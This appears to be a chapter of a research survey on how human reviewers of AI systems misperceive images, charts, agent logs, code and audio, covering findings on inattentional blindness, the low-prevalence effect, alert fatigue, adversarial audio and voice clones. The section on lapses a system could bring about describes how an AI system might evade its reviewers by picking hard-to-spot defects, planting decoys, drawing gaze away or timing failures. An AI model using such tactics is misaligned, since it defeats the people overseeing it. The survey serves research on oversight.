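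*The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to create new illusions. The team first took a picture of two identical grey squares, one against white and the other against black, and ran the model backwards so that it gradually turned the picture into noise. Partway through, the square against black became lighter than the one against white, which is also how people see them. To design new illusions, the team fixed patches of chosen colours in a picture while the model was generating it, and adjusted the picture until the patches drifted towards the brightness or colour that they wanted people to perceive. In tests, the resulting pictures fooled people too. Nobody had programmed the model with a theory of human brightness perception, so training on natural images seems to have been enough for it to share this bias.

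Other programs make pictures that change identity when someone turns them. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, used an ordinary diffusion model that follows text prompts. At each step of the generation, their program asks the model for two estimates of the noise still to be removed, one for the upright image with a prompt such as "a dog" and one for the rotated image with a prompt such as "a boot". It turns the second estimate back and averages the two:

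$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\epsilon(x, \text{"dog"}) + v^{-1}\big(\epsilon(v(x), \text{"boot"})\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the noisy image, $v$ rotates it and $v^{-1}$ rotates it back. The method works because a quarter turn only moves pixels around, so the noise keeps the statistics that the model learned to expect. It also works for mirror images, inverted colours and jigsaw pieces that fit together in two ways. Geng and colleagues suggest that these pictures can be regarded as adversarial examples against people. They also mention an artist, known as MrUgleh, who adapted a generator of QR codes to hide a large shape in the overall layout of a detailed scene.

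These pictures are demonstrations, and Geng and colleagues selected most of their examples for quality. They scored their images with a neural network that measures how well an image matches a caption. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports that such methods, particularly the faster ones, still had problems. For example, the two prompts can pull the image towards incompatible shapes, which leaves an unnatural blend.

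### What controlled tests have measured

In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone used visual anagrams in eight preregistered experiments. They generated several thousand images and kept six, each showing an animal in one orientation and an object in another, such as a dog and a boot or an elephant and a sofa. In a search task, people found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, 108 milliseconds faster than a target among others of its own kind, even though each animal picture was one of the object pictures rotated. The advantage was 124 milliseconds when participants had not been told what the pictures showed. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the pictures with blank silhouettes or written words.

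People therefore see the same image as different things depending on which way up it is, and quickly enough to affect where they look. *Controlling for everything* reports six similar experiments with pictures of large and small objects, in which most known effects of an object's usual size also persisted. But neither answer was wrong in these experiments, because the same picture is a good image of a dog one way up and of a boot the other. The need to discard thousands of images also suggests that the method produces few convincing ones without a person to choose them.

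*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deception. Forty-five people looked freely at a photograph while an eye tracker recorded up to ten points where their gaze rested. A diffusion model then generated a new version of the scene from the details at those points and a blurred copy of the rest. After five seconds, participants saw either the original or a generated version for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same picture. They judged 29.4 percent of the generated versions to be the same.

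Knowing where a person had looked made little difference. When the researchers chose the points at random, 12 other participants accepted 27.7 percent. In a follow-up, ten people accepted 54.5 percent with the full method, 45.8 percent when the model had only the blurred copy and 8.4 percent when it had only the details. Overall layout evidently matters much more than the details someone looked at. The full method's rate nearly doubled between the two experiments, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people can be deceived.

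Raina and colleagues also excluded photographs containing people, printed text or clocks. Their model drew these badly, and reviewers often need to check them. They did not optimize the pictures for acceptance, and the image features they selected as the best predictors explained only about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers, so an attacker would have had trouble predicting which versions would pass. The result is a reason to show reviewers the earlier and later versions of an image side by side, so that they don't have to rely on memory.

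### Charts that exaggerate a difference

People who oversee AI systems often judge them from plots and dashboards, where a misleading picture needs no optimization at all. Suppose that one model answers 91 percent of questions correctly and another answers 93 percent. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at $t$ instead of zero, the ratio of the bars' heights is

$$\frac{93 - t}{91 - t}.$$

Every number on the chart is correct wherever the axis starts, but the relative heights of the bars change. The second bar is about 2 percent taller than the first if the axis starts at zero, 18 percent taller if it starts at 80, and three times as tall if it starts at 90.

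Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that people judged differences to be larger when the axis started above zero, and that teaching them about the problem did not remove the error. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were also susceptible, though the quantitative students were slightly more resistant when the researchers gave no warning. Like the checker shadow, a truncated graph still misleads people who know how it works, perhaps because they still see the exaggerated bars.

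In a series of online experiments, *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) found that the exaggeration also persisted in designs meant to draw attention to the missing part of the axis. However, *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues) tested four ways of correcting such charts in two surveys, and all four had positive effects. These findings are compatible because a correction can reduce an error without removing it.

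Requiring every axis to start at zero would cause other mistakes. Correll and colleagues give examples in which a shortened axis helps the reader. If a safety filter improves from catching 99.7 percent of harmful outputs to 99.9 percent, bars drawn from zero look identical, although the share that gets through has fallen by two thirds. A chart of that share, 0.3 percent against 0.1 percent, can start at zero and still show the improvement.

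## What reviewers miss when attention is elsewhere or problems are rare

Someone misled by the checker shadow or a truncated chart is at least examining the misleading part. Reviewers also overlook things they would recognize at once if someone pointed to them, even though their eyes receive the image normally. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when someone busy with one task misses something unexpected in plain view, and change blindness when someone fails to notice a difference between one view of a scene and the next.

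### Looking without noticing

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, filmed two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked viewers to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46 percent did not report seeing her, even when asked directly.

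In half of the films, the researchers had superimposed separate recordings, which made everyone look partly transparent. But a third of viewers still missed the event in the films shot normally. In another version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and only 6 of 12 viewers noticed it.

How often viewers noticed the event depended heavily on their task. People who counted bounced and thrown passes separately noticed it 45 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who kept a single count. Viewers who followed the black team noticed the black gorilla 58 percent of the time, compared with only 27 percent for those who followed the white team. Noticing had little to do with counting errors, so neglecting the task does not fully explain why some people saw the gorilla.

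Forgetting probably doesn't explain why viewers fail to report the intruder. Simons and Chabris cite an earlier experiment in which researchers stopped the film while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court, and only 7 percent of viewers mentioned her. However, *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer evidence of some awareness in people who don't knowingly see the object. "Blindness" may therefore be too strong a word, but a trace of awareness helps oversight only if it leads the reviewer to speak up.

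In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar test on radiologists. They asked the radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few slices of one scan. Only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts, and none of the untrained participants did. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, so a record of where reviewers looked is poor evidence of what they noticed.

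The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on radiology. Some of the unexpected objects in them were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass, unlike a gorilla, which radiologists could reasonably ignore. Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the original film more often than novices do, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can also make people more likely to miss something unexpected.

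People can also miss large changes in what they see, which is called change blindness. In experiments that Simons and Chabris review, viewers often failed to notice that two people in a photograph had exchanged heads when the swap happened during an eye movement. A blank screen between the two versions also makes changes very hard to find. In another experiment, a passer-by was giving directions to a researcher when people carrying a door walked between them and a different researcher took over. Many passers-by didn't notice even though they had been attending to the person they were talking to, so attention alone was not enough. A reviewer who looks back at a web page or document after an AI agent has edited it could miss a change in the same way.

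People can also miss an object they are looking for because it doesn't match their expectations of the scene. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave 60 people one second to find a named object in a computer-generated scene, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In some scenes the object was three or four times too large for its surroundings. Among objects that were easy to recognize on their own, people missed 29 percent of the oversized ones and 16 percent of the normal-sized ones. Even when their gaze landed on the object, they missed 24 percent of the oversized ones, twice the rate for normal-sized ones. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, people found it almost every time.

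Three neural networks that locate objects in pictures had no such difficulty, but they made a different mistake. One of them gave a 50 percent probability that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. People rarely made this kind of error. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that ignoring objects of an implausible size is a useful strategy, since it quickly rules out lookalikes and real objects are rarely the wrong size. It becomes a weakness only if someone can choose which unusual cases a person will face. An attacker who used these networks as surrogates would not discover this weakness, because the networks don't have it.

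### Why people miss more when problems are rare

The radiologists weren't expecting a gorilla, but people also miss things they have been told to look for if those things seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for a target in cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

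Signal detection theory gives a simple account of this. The balanced reviewer described earlier has a sensitivity of 2, with miss and false alarm rates of about 16 percent each. If harmless cases average 0 on the scale of evidence and problem cases average 2, this reviewer's neutral criterion is halfway between them, at 1. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag cases and raises the criterion to 1.7, misses rise to about 38 percent and false alarms fall to about 4.5 percent, with no change in sensitivity.

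This shift makes sense for anyone who is trying to avoid mistakes. Let $p$ be the prevalence, and suppose a miss is $k$ times as costly as a false alarm. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}.$$

When half of the cases contain a problem and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the neutral criterion is best. At a prevalence of 1 percent, if the errors are still equally bad, the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the best criterion is 2.3 higher than the neutral one. The table compares three criteria on 1,000 outputs, ten of them harmful.

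| Criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16% | 16% | 1.6 | 158 | 160 |
| 0.7 higher | 38% | 4.5% | 3.8 | 44 | 48 |
| 2.3 higher | 90% | 0.05% | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible should therefore accept missing nine of the ten harmful outputs. The neutral criterion is the best choice at this prevalence only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An employer may believe that it is, but reviewers see the delays and complaints from false alarms every day and may never hear about the problems they missed.

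People don't shift their criterion nearly as far as the bottom row. If sensitivity stayed constant in the 2005 experiment, the rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent corresponds to a criterion about 0.95 higher. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether the criterion is what changes. Low prevalence made people considerably more reluctant to report a target, with a standardized difference of 1.80 (95 percent interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

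The 1.80 figure is probably too high. The larger and more precise experiments found smaller shifts, which suggests that small studies with weak results often went unpublished. The researchers could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the experiments used prevalences of 2 to 5 percent, so they provide little evidence about problems that occur once in a thousand cases.

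In a search, when people stop looking can change as well as their criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that has a separate threshold for giving up. A reviewer who checks a long log of an agent's actions may miss a bad one because the evidence seemed too weak, or because they stopped reading before reaching it.

Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people often notice the target just after they have pressed the wrong key. They had 20 people search displays of objects for tools, and let half of the participants correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. With corrections, they missed 4 and 10 percent, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But each participant made 1,400 judgements at less than three seconds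 each. Reviewers who click through approvals at that speed may well make this kind of error, and it may be too late to correct it once they have approved a payment or the deletion of a file.

The effect also occurs in slower, expert work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on a health management site, describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. The researchers then had six radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, so half the cases showed cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites this study as evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists, and notes that most attempts to reduce it have had limited success.

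Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some experiments where people sorted borderline cases without feedback, they did the opposite and widened the category as clear examples became scarce. A reviewer judging whether replies are offensive might similarly start flagging milder ones. In search tasks, though, withholding feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

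Harmful actions are rare in a mostly well-behaved AI system, so overseeing one is a low-prevalence task. If an agent does something harmful in one action out of a thousand, a person who reviews every action sees 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. Software that sends reviewers only doubtful cases raises the prevalence, but not necessarily by much. In the phishing detector that NIST described, only about 2 percent of the cases sent to analysts were deliberate evasions.

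Any particular kind of failure is rarer than failure overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a mobile game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of this gap may come from lack of practice with the rarest items. Reviewers of AI systems would also lack practice with rare failures, and might never have seen the most serious ones.

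Fewer harmful outputs get past reviewers when a system is reliable, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 harmful ones if half were harmful, and 3 of 10 if 1 percent were. It is dangerous to assume that a reviewer who caught 93 percent of problems in a test where they were common will catch the same share at work if they are rare there.

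### Long watches and too many alerts

Much oversight consists of waiting for something to go wrong. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated wartime radar work by having people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that it is often hard to tell whether people in such tasks have become less able to detect a signal or just more reluctant to report one.

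*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in watch-keeping experiments appears only briefly, whereas in medical screening an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Supervising an AI agent live is more like watch-keeping, and reading a log of its actions afterwards is more like reading an X-ray. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated web pages, with the agent's written plan beside a live view of its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so fast.

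Low prevalence also undermines alerts, which are meant to spare people from watching constantly. Suppose software reviews the 1,000 outputs from the table with the neutral criterion, and a person checks whatever it flags. It flags about 166 outputs, of which only 8 are harmful. After dismissing nearly 20 false alarms for every real one, the person has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too, so alert fatigue can set in even when the software is fairly accurate.

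Reviewers also miss harmful requests for approval when nearly all requests are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompts were uninformative. For example, a request to run a routine installation script does not show what the script will do. These are all reports of something going wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

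*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a single line of raw command, which a non-technical user usually cannot judge. Even technical users may not try to judge it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A person who approves without reading has no sensitivity, however good their judgement would be if they looked, so asking them more often adds approvals to the record without adding any review.

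### What people miss when they check AI agents

The most detailed evidence on checking an agent's work comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the fault. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

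Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects before handing over the code. In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Time was a better indicator than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, which is consistent with careful reading. Gaze did not reliably distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed, much as looking at the gorilla had not distinguished the radiologists who noticed it from those who didn't.

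Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so low prevalence cannot explain these misses. A better explanation is that people took a passed check as proof that the work was correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found the same habit among working developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. When real agents are usually right, defects could be rare and reviewers could also trust passed checks too much, so the miss rate might be higher than in the laboratory.

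Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people vigilant only briefly. However, the 1 in 11 result comes from just six people, and the order of the tasks made little difference overall. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those after one.

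Errors are also easy to miss outside programming. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to run several web tasks at once with an agent that showed its steps and screenshots. Of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

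*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* gives a more favourable result. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as boxes ticked in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for dark patterns when supervising an agent. They concentrated on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, but they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. In signal detection terms, they had a low criterion for stopping, which protected them from manipulation and presumably also ended some harmless tasks. People may not stay this cautious for long with an agent that is nearly always right.

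### Lapses that a system could bring about

No AI system arranged any of these lapses; experimenters chose the gorilla and the silent defects. An optimized system could in principle make lapses more frequent, but only if they depend on something it can influence. If a reviewer misses some kinds of problems much more often than others, the system could raise the miss rate by choosing those kinds, but this wouldn't work on a reviewer who glances away at random and misses 16 percent of every kind.

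Several experiments show such differences. When Simons and Chabris used the transparent film and the easier counting task, 8 percent of viewers following the white team noticed the gorilla, compared with 67 percent of those following the black team. Each group had only 12 people, but the contrast is consistent with the larger comparison between the teams. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect in 75 percent of attempts at one task and 8 percent at another. On average they missed 61 percent of the defects, but a system that produced only the hardest kind would get about 92 percent of them past similar reviewers. Some of that difference comes from how hard the code was to understand rather than from where people directed their attention, but an optimizer could exploit either.

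A system might also influence where reviewers look. Leon Gatys and colleagues reported in *Guiding Human Gaze with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that a network could edit photographs so that people looked at chosen objects more or less often, though the effect depended on what the picture showed. Drawing reviewers' eyes away from a problem would matter most when they have little time. But Gatys and colleagues did not test whether such edits make people overlook a problem they have been asked to find, and the radiologists' eye movements suggest that noticing a problem depends only partly on where people look.

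A decoy might work better, since it would give the reviewer something to judge as well as something to look at. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Similarly, a reviewer might correct one conspicuous but harmless flaw in an AI output and approve the rest without noticing other problems. No study described here has tested this with AI outputs.

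An AI system could also time its failures for when reviewers are less vigilant. A long run of good behaviour makes problems rarer and reviewers more reluctant to flag the next one. This happens with any reliable system, even one that isn't deceptive. To exploit the effect deliberately, a system would need to predict when reviewers were least careful. The experiments show that expectations and recent events can change what people catch, but not that an AI system has learned to time its failures accordingly.

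A system could find these weaknesses from reviewers' decisions, without a model of human attention. Surrogate networks would miss some of them, such as people's failure to notice the giant toothbrush, but each decision to approve or reject gives some information about what gets past people. The system would need many such decisions and a training process that rewarded it for approval even when the reviewer had missed something.

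## Sounds that listeners misjudge

Reviewers check recordings as well as pictures, and many read transcripts made by software. Mistakes can enter in three ways. The software may transcribe words from a sound that people hear only as noise, music or a different sentence. People may mishear what someone said. They may also mistake a synthetic voice for a human one, even if they understand every word.

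### Words that software hears and people do not

People often can't hear a quiet sound while a louder one is playing. Psychologists call this auditory masking, and it is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz. While it plays, other tones near 1,000 hertz have to be louder than usual to be heard. A loud sound can also hide a quieter one that comes shortly after it or very shortly before it. MP3 compression makes files smaller by discarding detail that people wouldn't hear because of masking.

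An attacker can use the same model of hearing to add sound where people are unlikely to notice it. A perturbation budget based on masking therefore reflects human perception directly, unlike the pixel limits used for images.

Earlier hidden commands were easier to notice. Some sounded like noise, and Schönherr and colleagues point out that most people could not understand them but that a thoughtful listener might become suspicious. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) explains that hiding speech this way is difficult because people can follow one voice among several and understand speech against background noise. They do worse with broken-up or random sound and are poor at telling high frequencies apart. Other researchers hid commands in songs or sent them by ultrasound, which some microphones pick up but people can't hear. *Security and Privacy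 Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) also describes commands disguised as very fast speech.

Schönherr and colleagues used masking to alter recordings so that Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition program, would transcribe text they chose. They succeeded in up to 98 percent of cases when they fed the sound file directly into the program. They then asked 22 people in a soundproofed room to type what they heard, replaying each clip as often as they liked. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59 percent for the original recordings and 12.61 percent for the altered ones. Both rates are high because the sentences were difficult and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. Nobody picked up the hidden text. The only words from it in their answers were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which the original sentences also contained.

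The listeners may still have noticed that something was wrong with the sound. In a second test, 27 people compared the altered recordings with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. For one recording of birdsong, the difference was barely perceptible. A reviewer would rarely have the original for comparison, so the first test is closer to real use.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes a later refinement by Qin and colleagues, which also relied on masking and produced changes people could not hear. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a larger listening test, in which 200 volunteers compared altered ten-second music clips with the originals, across 18,000 pairs. The researchers used these judgements to check the software that usually scores sound quality, and concluded that a measure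 closer to human hearing was needed.

Recent results that rely on software to predict how people hear altered speech call for caution. *TransferBreaker* (2026) analyses about four hours of altered Polish speech in which the added sound had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, or about 1/22 of its amplitude. A program that predicts intelligibility gave the recordings 0.97 out of 1, and another that predicts sound quality gave them 3.0 on a scale that ends at about 4.5. People might still hear a faint hiss in the pauses between words, where there is no speech to mask it.

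Speech translation software is vulnerable too. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports audio changes that, by automatic measures, harmed sound quality less than random noise of the same energy did. Someone who needs a translation usually can't check it by listening, because they don't understand the original.

In all these attacks, the software transcribes the audio incorrectly, but people still hear the original speech or music. The attacks therefore mainly threaten reviewers who rely on the software's transcripts.

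### Words that people mishear

People use their eyes as well as their ears to understand speech. In the McGurk effect, they hear a different consonant when they watch lips that don't match the sound. For example, when a recorded "baa" is played with a video of someone mouthing "vaa", people may hear "vaa" or "gaa" (Guan and Valiant, 2019, *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*). The effect persists in people who know about the mismatch, and its strength varies between individuals and languages.

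Guan and Valiant tested how susceptible ordinary speech is to this illusion. They sampled 200 common words, found 147 that contained a vulnerable sound, and paired recordings of these words with videos of slightly different words. Twenty people each watched half of the videos and heard the other half of the words without video. They misheard 24.8 percent of the words with the mismatched video and 10.0 percent with sound alone.

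The effect also occurred in whole sentences, where context might have helped people recover the right words. The researchers chose 32 sentences from the novel *Little Women* that they expected to be vulnerable, and about 1,200 online participants each watched six once. Participants misheard 32.8 percent of the sentences with mismatched video, compared with 13.4 percent with the original video. Some heard "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday". Both rates would be lower for speech in general because the sentences were chosen for their expected vulnerability. The illusion also left some warning signs, because even participants who got a sentence right were much less sure of it when the lips didn't match.

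Guan and Valiant also fitted a simple model that used the vulnerable sounds in a word, and their positions, to predict how much a mismatched video would mislead people. On words left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effect. The video lowered listeners' accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points on the words the model rated most vulnerable. Building this surrogate from people's mistakes took only a few thousand answers from 20 people. An attacker could use such a model to choose which words to target, but would also need to control a screen the listener was watching.

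Listeners also fill in missing speech sounds, an effect called phonemic restoration. In 1970 Richard Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough. People believed they had heard the missing sound and could not say exactly where the cough came. When Warren left a silent gap instead, they could locate it. A cough could have masked the speech sound, so listeners reasonably assume the sound was there. For the same reason, someone transcribing a noisy recording may sincerely report a word that the recording does not contain.

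Expectation can even determine whether people hear speech at all. In 1981 Robert Remez and colleagues reduced a spoken sentence to three whistling tones that followed its main changes in frequency. Most people who were told nothing about the tones heard whistles or electronic noises, while people who knew to listen for a sentence could often make out words. This sine-wave speech shows that changes in frequency carry much of the message, even without the usual qualities of a voice. It also suggests that reviewers who read a proposed transcript before listening to a poor recording may hear the transcript's words whether or not they are accurate.

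People can also disagree about a recording when they have the same expectations. In 2018, about half of the people who listened to a clip of the word "Laurel" heard it correctly, while the other half heard "Yanny" or something similar. Both groups were very confident. The clip's lower frequencies suggest "Laurel" and its higher ones suggest "Yanny", and people differ in how much weight they give to each. The photograph known as "The Dress" is a visual equivalent.

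Guan and Valiant searched 5,000 synthetic recordings of words for ones with a balance of frequencies similar to that of the "Yanny or Laurel" clip. They filtered and slowed the five most promising, then played them to 15 people, who disagreed about what they heard in all five. For one clip, five people heard "worlds", four heard "yikes" or "yites", and six heard "nights" or "lights". Two of these listeners picked at random would agree only about 30 percent of the time, so a second reviewer would probably expose the ambiguity. The researchers think that most words can't be turned into such illusions.

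These clips were designed to be ambiguous, not to make listeners hear a particular wrong word. As of 2026, it appears that no one has published an experiment in which a sound optimized against neural networks made people hear a word chosen in advance, so the image experiments by Elsayed, Gaziv and their colleagues have no known equivalent for hearing. This may be because people are hard to fool this way, or because few researchers have tried.

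Metamers, which are different inputs that a network treats as alike, give one reason to expect difficulty. Feather and colleagues made them from clear speech, using two networks whose first stage imitates how the ear separates frequencies. Participants then tried to identify the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options. They recognized far fewer words when the clips matched the original speech only at the networks' later stages. Imitating the ear at the first stage was evidently not enough to make the rest of the network respond like a listener. An attacker who used these networks as surrogates would therefore face the same problem as with standard image classifiers.

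### Voices that people take for human

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Software can produce one from a small sample of that person's speech. People have used voice clones for fraud and, in January 2024, for automated calls in President Biden's voice that told Democrats not to vote in a primary election. In these cases listeners usually hear the words correctly but are wrong about who, or what, is speaking.

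Recognizing a voice is weak evidence of who is speaking, because listeners often mistake a clone for the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. In the other, 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, without having been told that some clips might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener called them the same person 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for two real clips of one person and 11 percent for real clips of two people who sounded alike.

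In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared voice clones with generic synthetic voices that did not imitate anyone. Groups of 50 listeners identified about 60 percent of the generic voices as synthetic but performed close to chance on the clones. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 new listeners on the same clones and human recordings. These listeners could play each clip only once, and they were right 54 percent of the time. Their confidence was almost no guide to their accuracy, averaging 3.83 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.74 for wrong ones.

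The largest test, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), covered many more kinds of synthetic speech, with fakes from 138 systems. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game. Players identified 71.2 percent of the fakes overall, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services. The table gives the results of these experiments, with sensitivity ($d'$) calculated from the two rates.

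| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes caught (hit rate) | Real voices called fake (false alarm rate) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones mixed with generic voices | 50 | 30% | 28% | 0.1 |
| Ivory and colleagues, clones played once | 172 | 51.4% | 43.5% | 0.2 |
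| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 1,768 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |

Differences between the studies' recordings probably explain much of the variation in their results. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and obvious faults from both the real and the synthetic clips, which left listeners with fewer clues they might use. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech, and Müller and Choong included speech from older systems that is easier to recognize as synthetic.

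Müller and Choong compare their results with a similar game from 2021, in which people caught 72.9 percent of fakes and accepted 72.7 percent of real recordings. They conclude that people hear the signs of synthesis about as well as before but distrust real speech more. However, if people catch roughly the same share of fakes but mistake more real recordings for fakes, their sensitivity has fallen. On these figures, $d'$ dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9, and the criterion shifted only slightly towards answering "fake". The later game also used different fakes and included real recordings from newer collections.

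Whether listeners accept a voice as human also depends on the other voices they hear with it. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners accepted the same 40 human recordings 81 percent of the time when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, and 62 percent when they were clones. Convincing fakes can make people doubt real voices within a single test, so the change since 2021 need not reflect growing distrust in everyday life.

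Training has helped listeners only a little. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after about 12 minutes of listening to recordings labelled as human or AI. For the closest imitations, $d'$ rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the gains were not statistically reliable for any type of voice. The listeners' brain responses to human and synthetic speech began to differ, so longer training might teach people to use differences that they already register. In the game by Müller and Choong, which told players the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67 percent in the first five rounds and 71 percent among people who had played more than 15. Some of this gain may be due to better players playing for longer.

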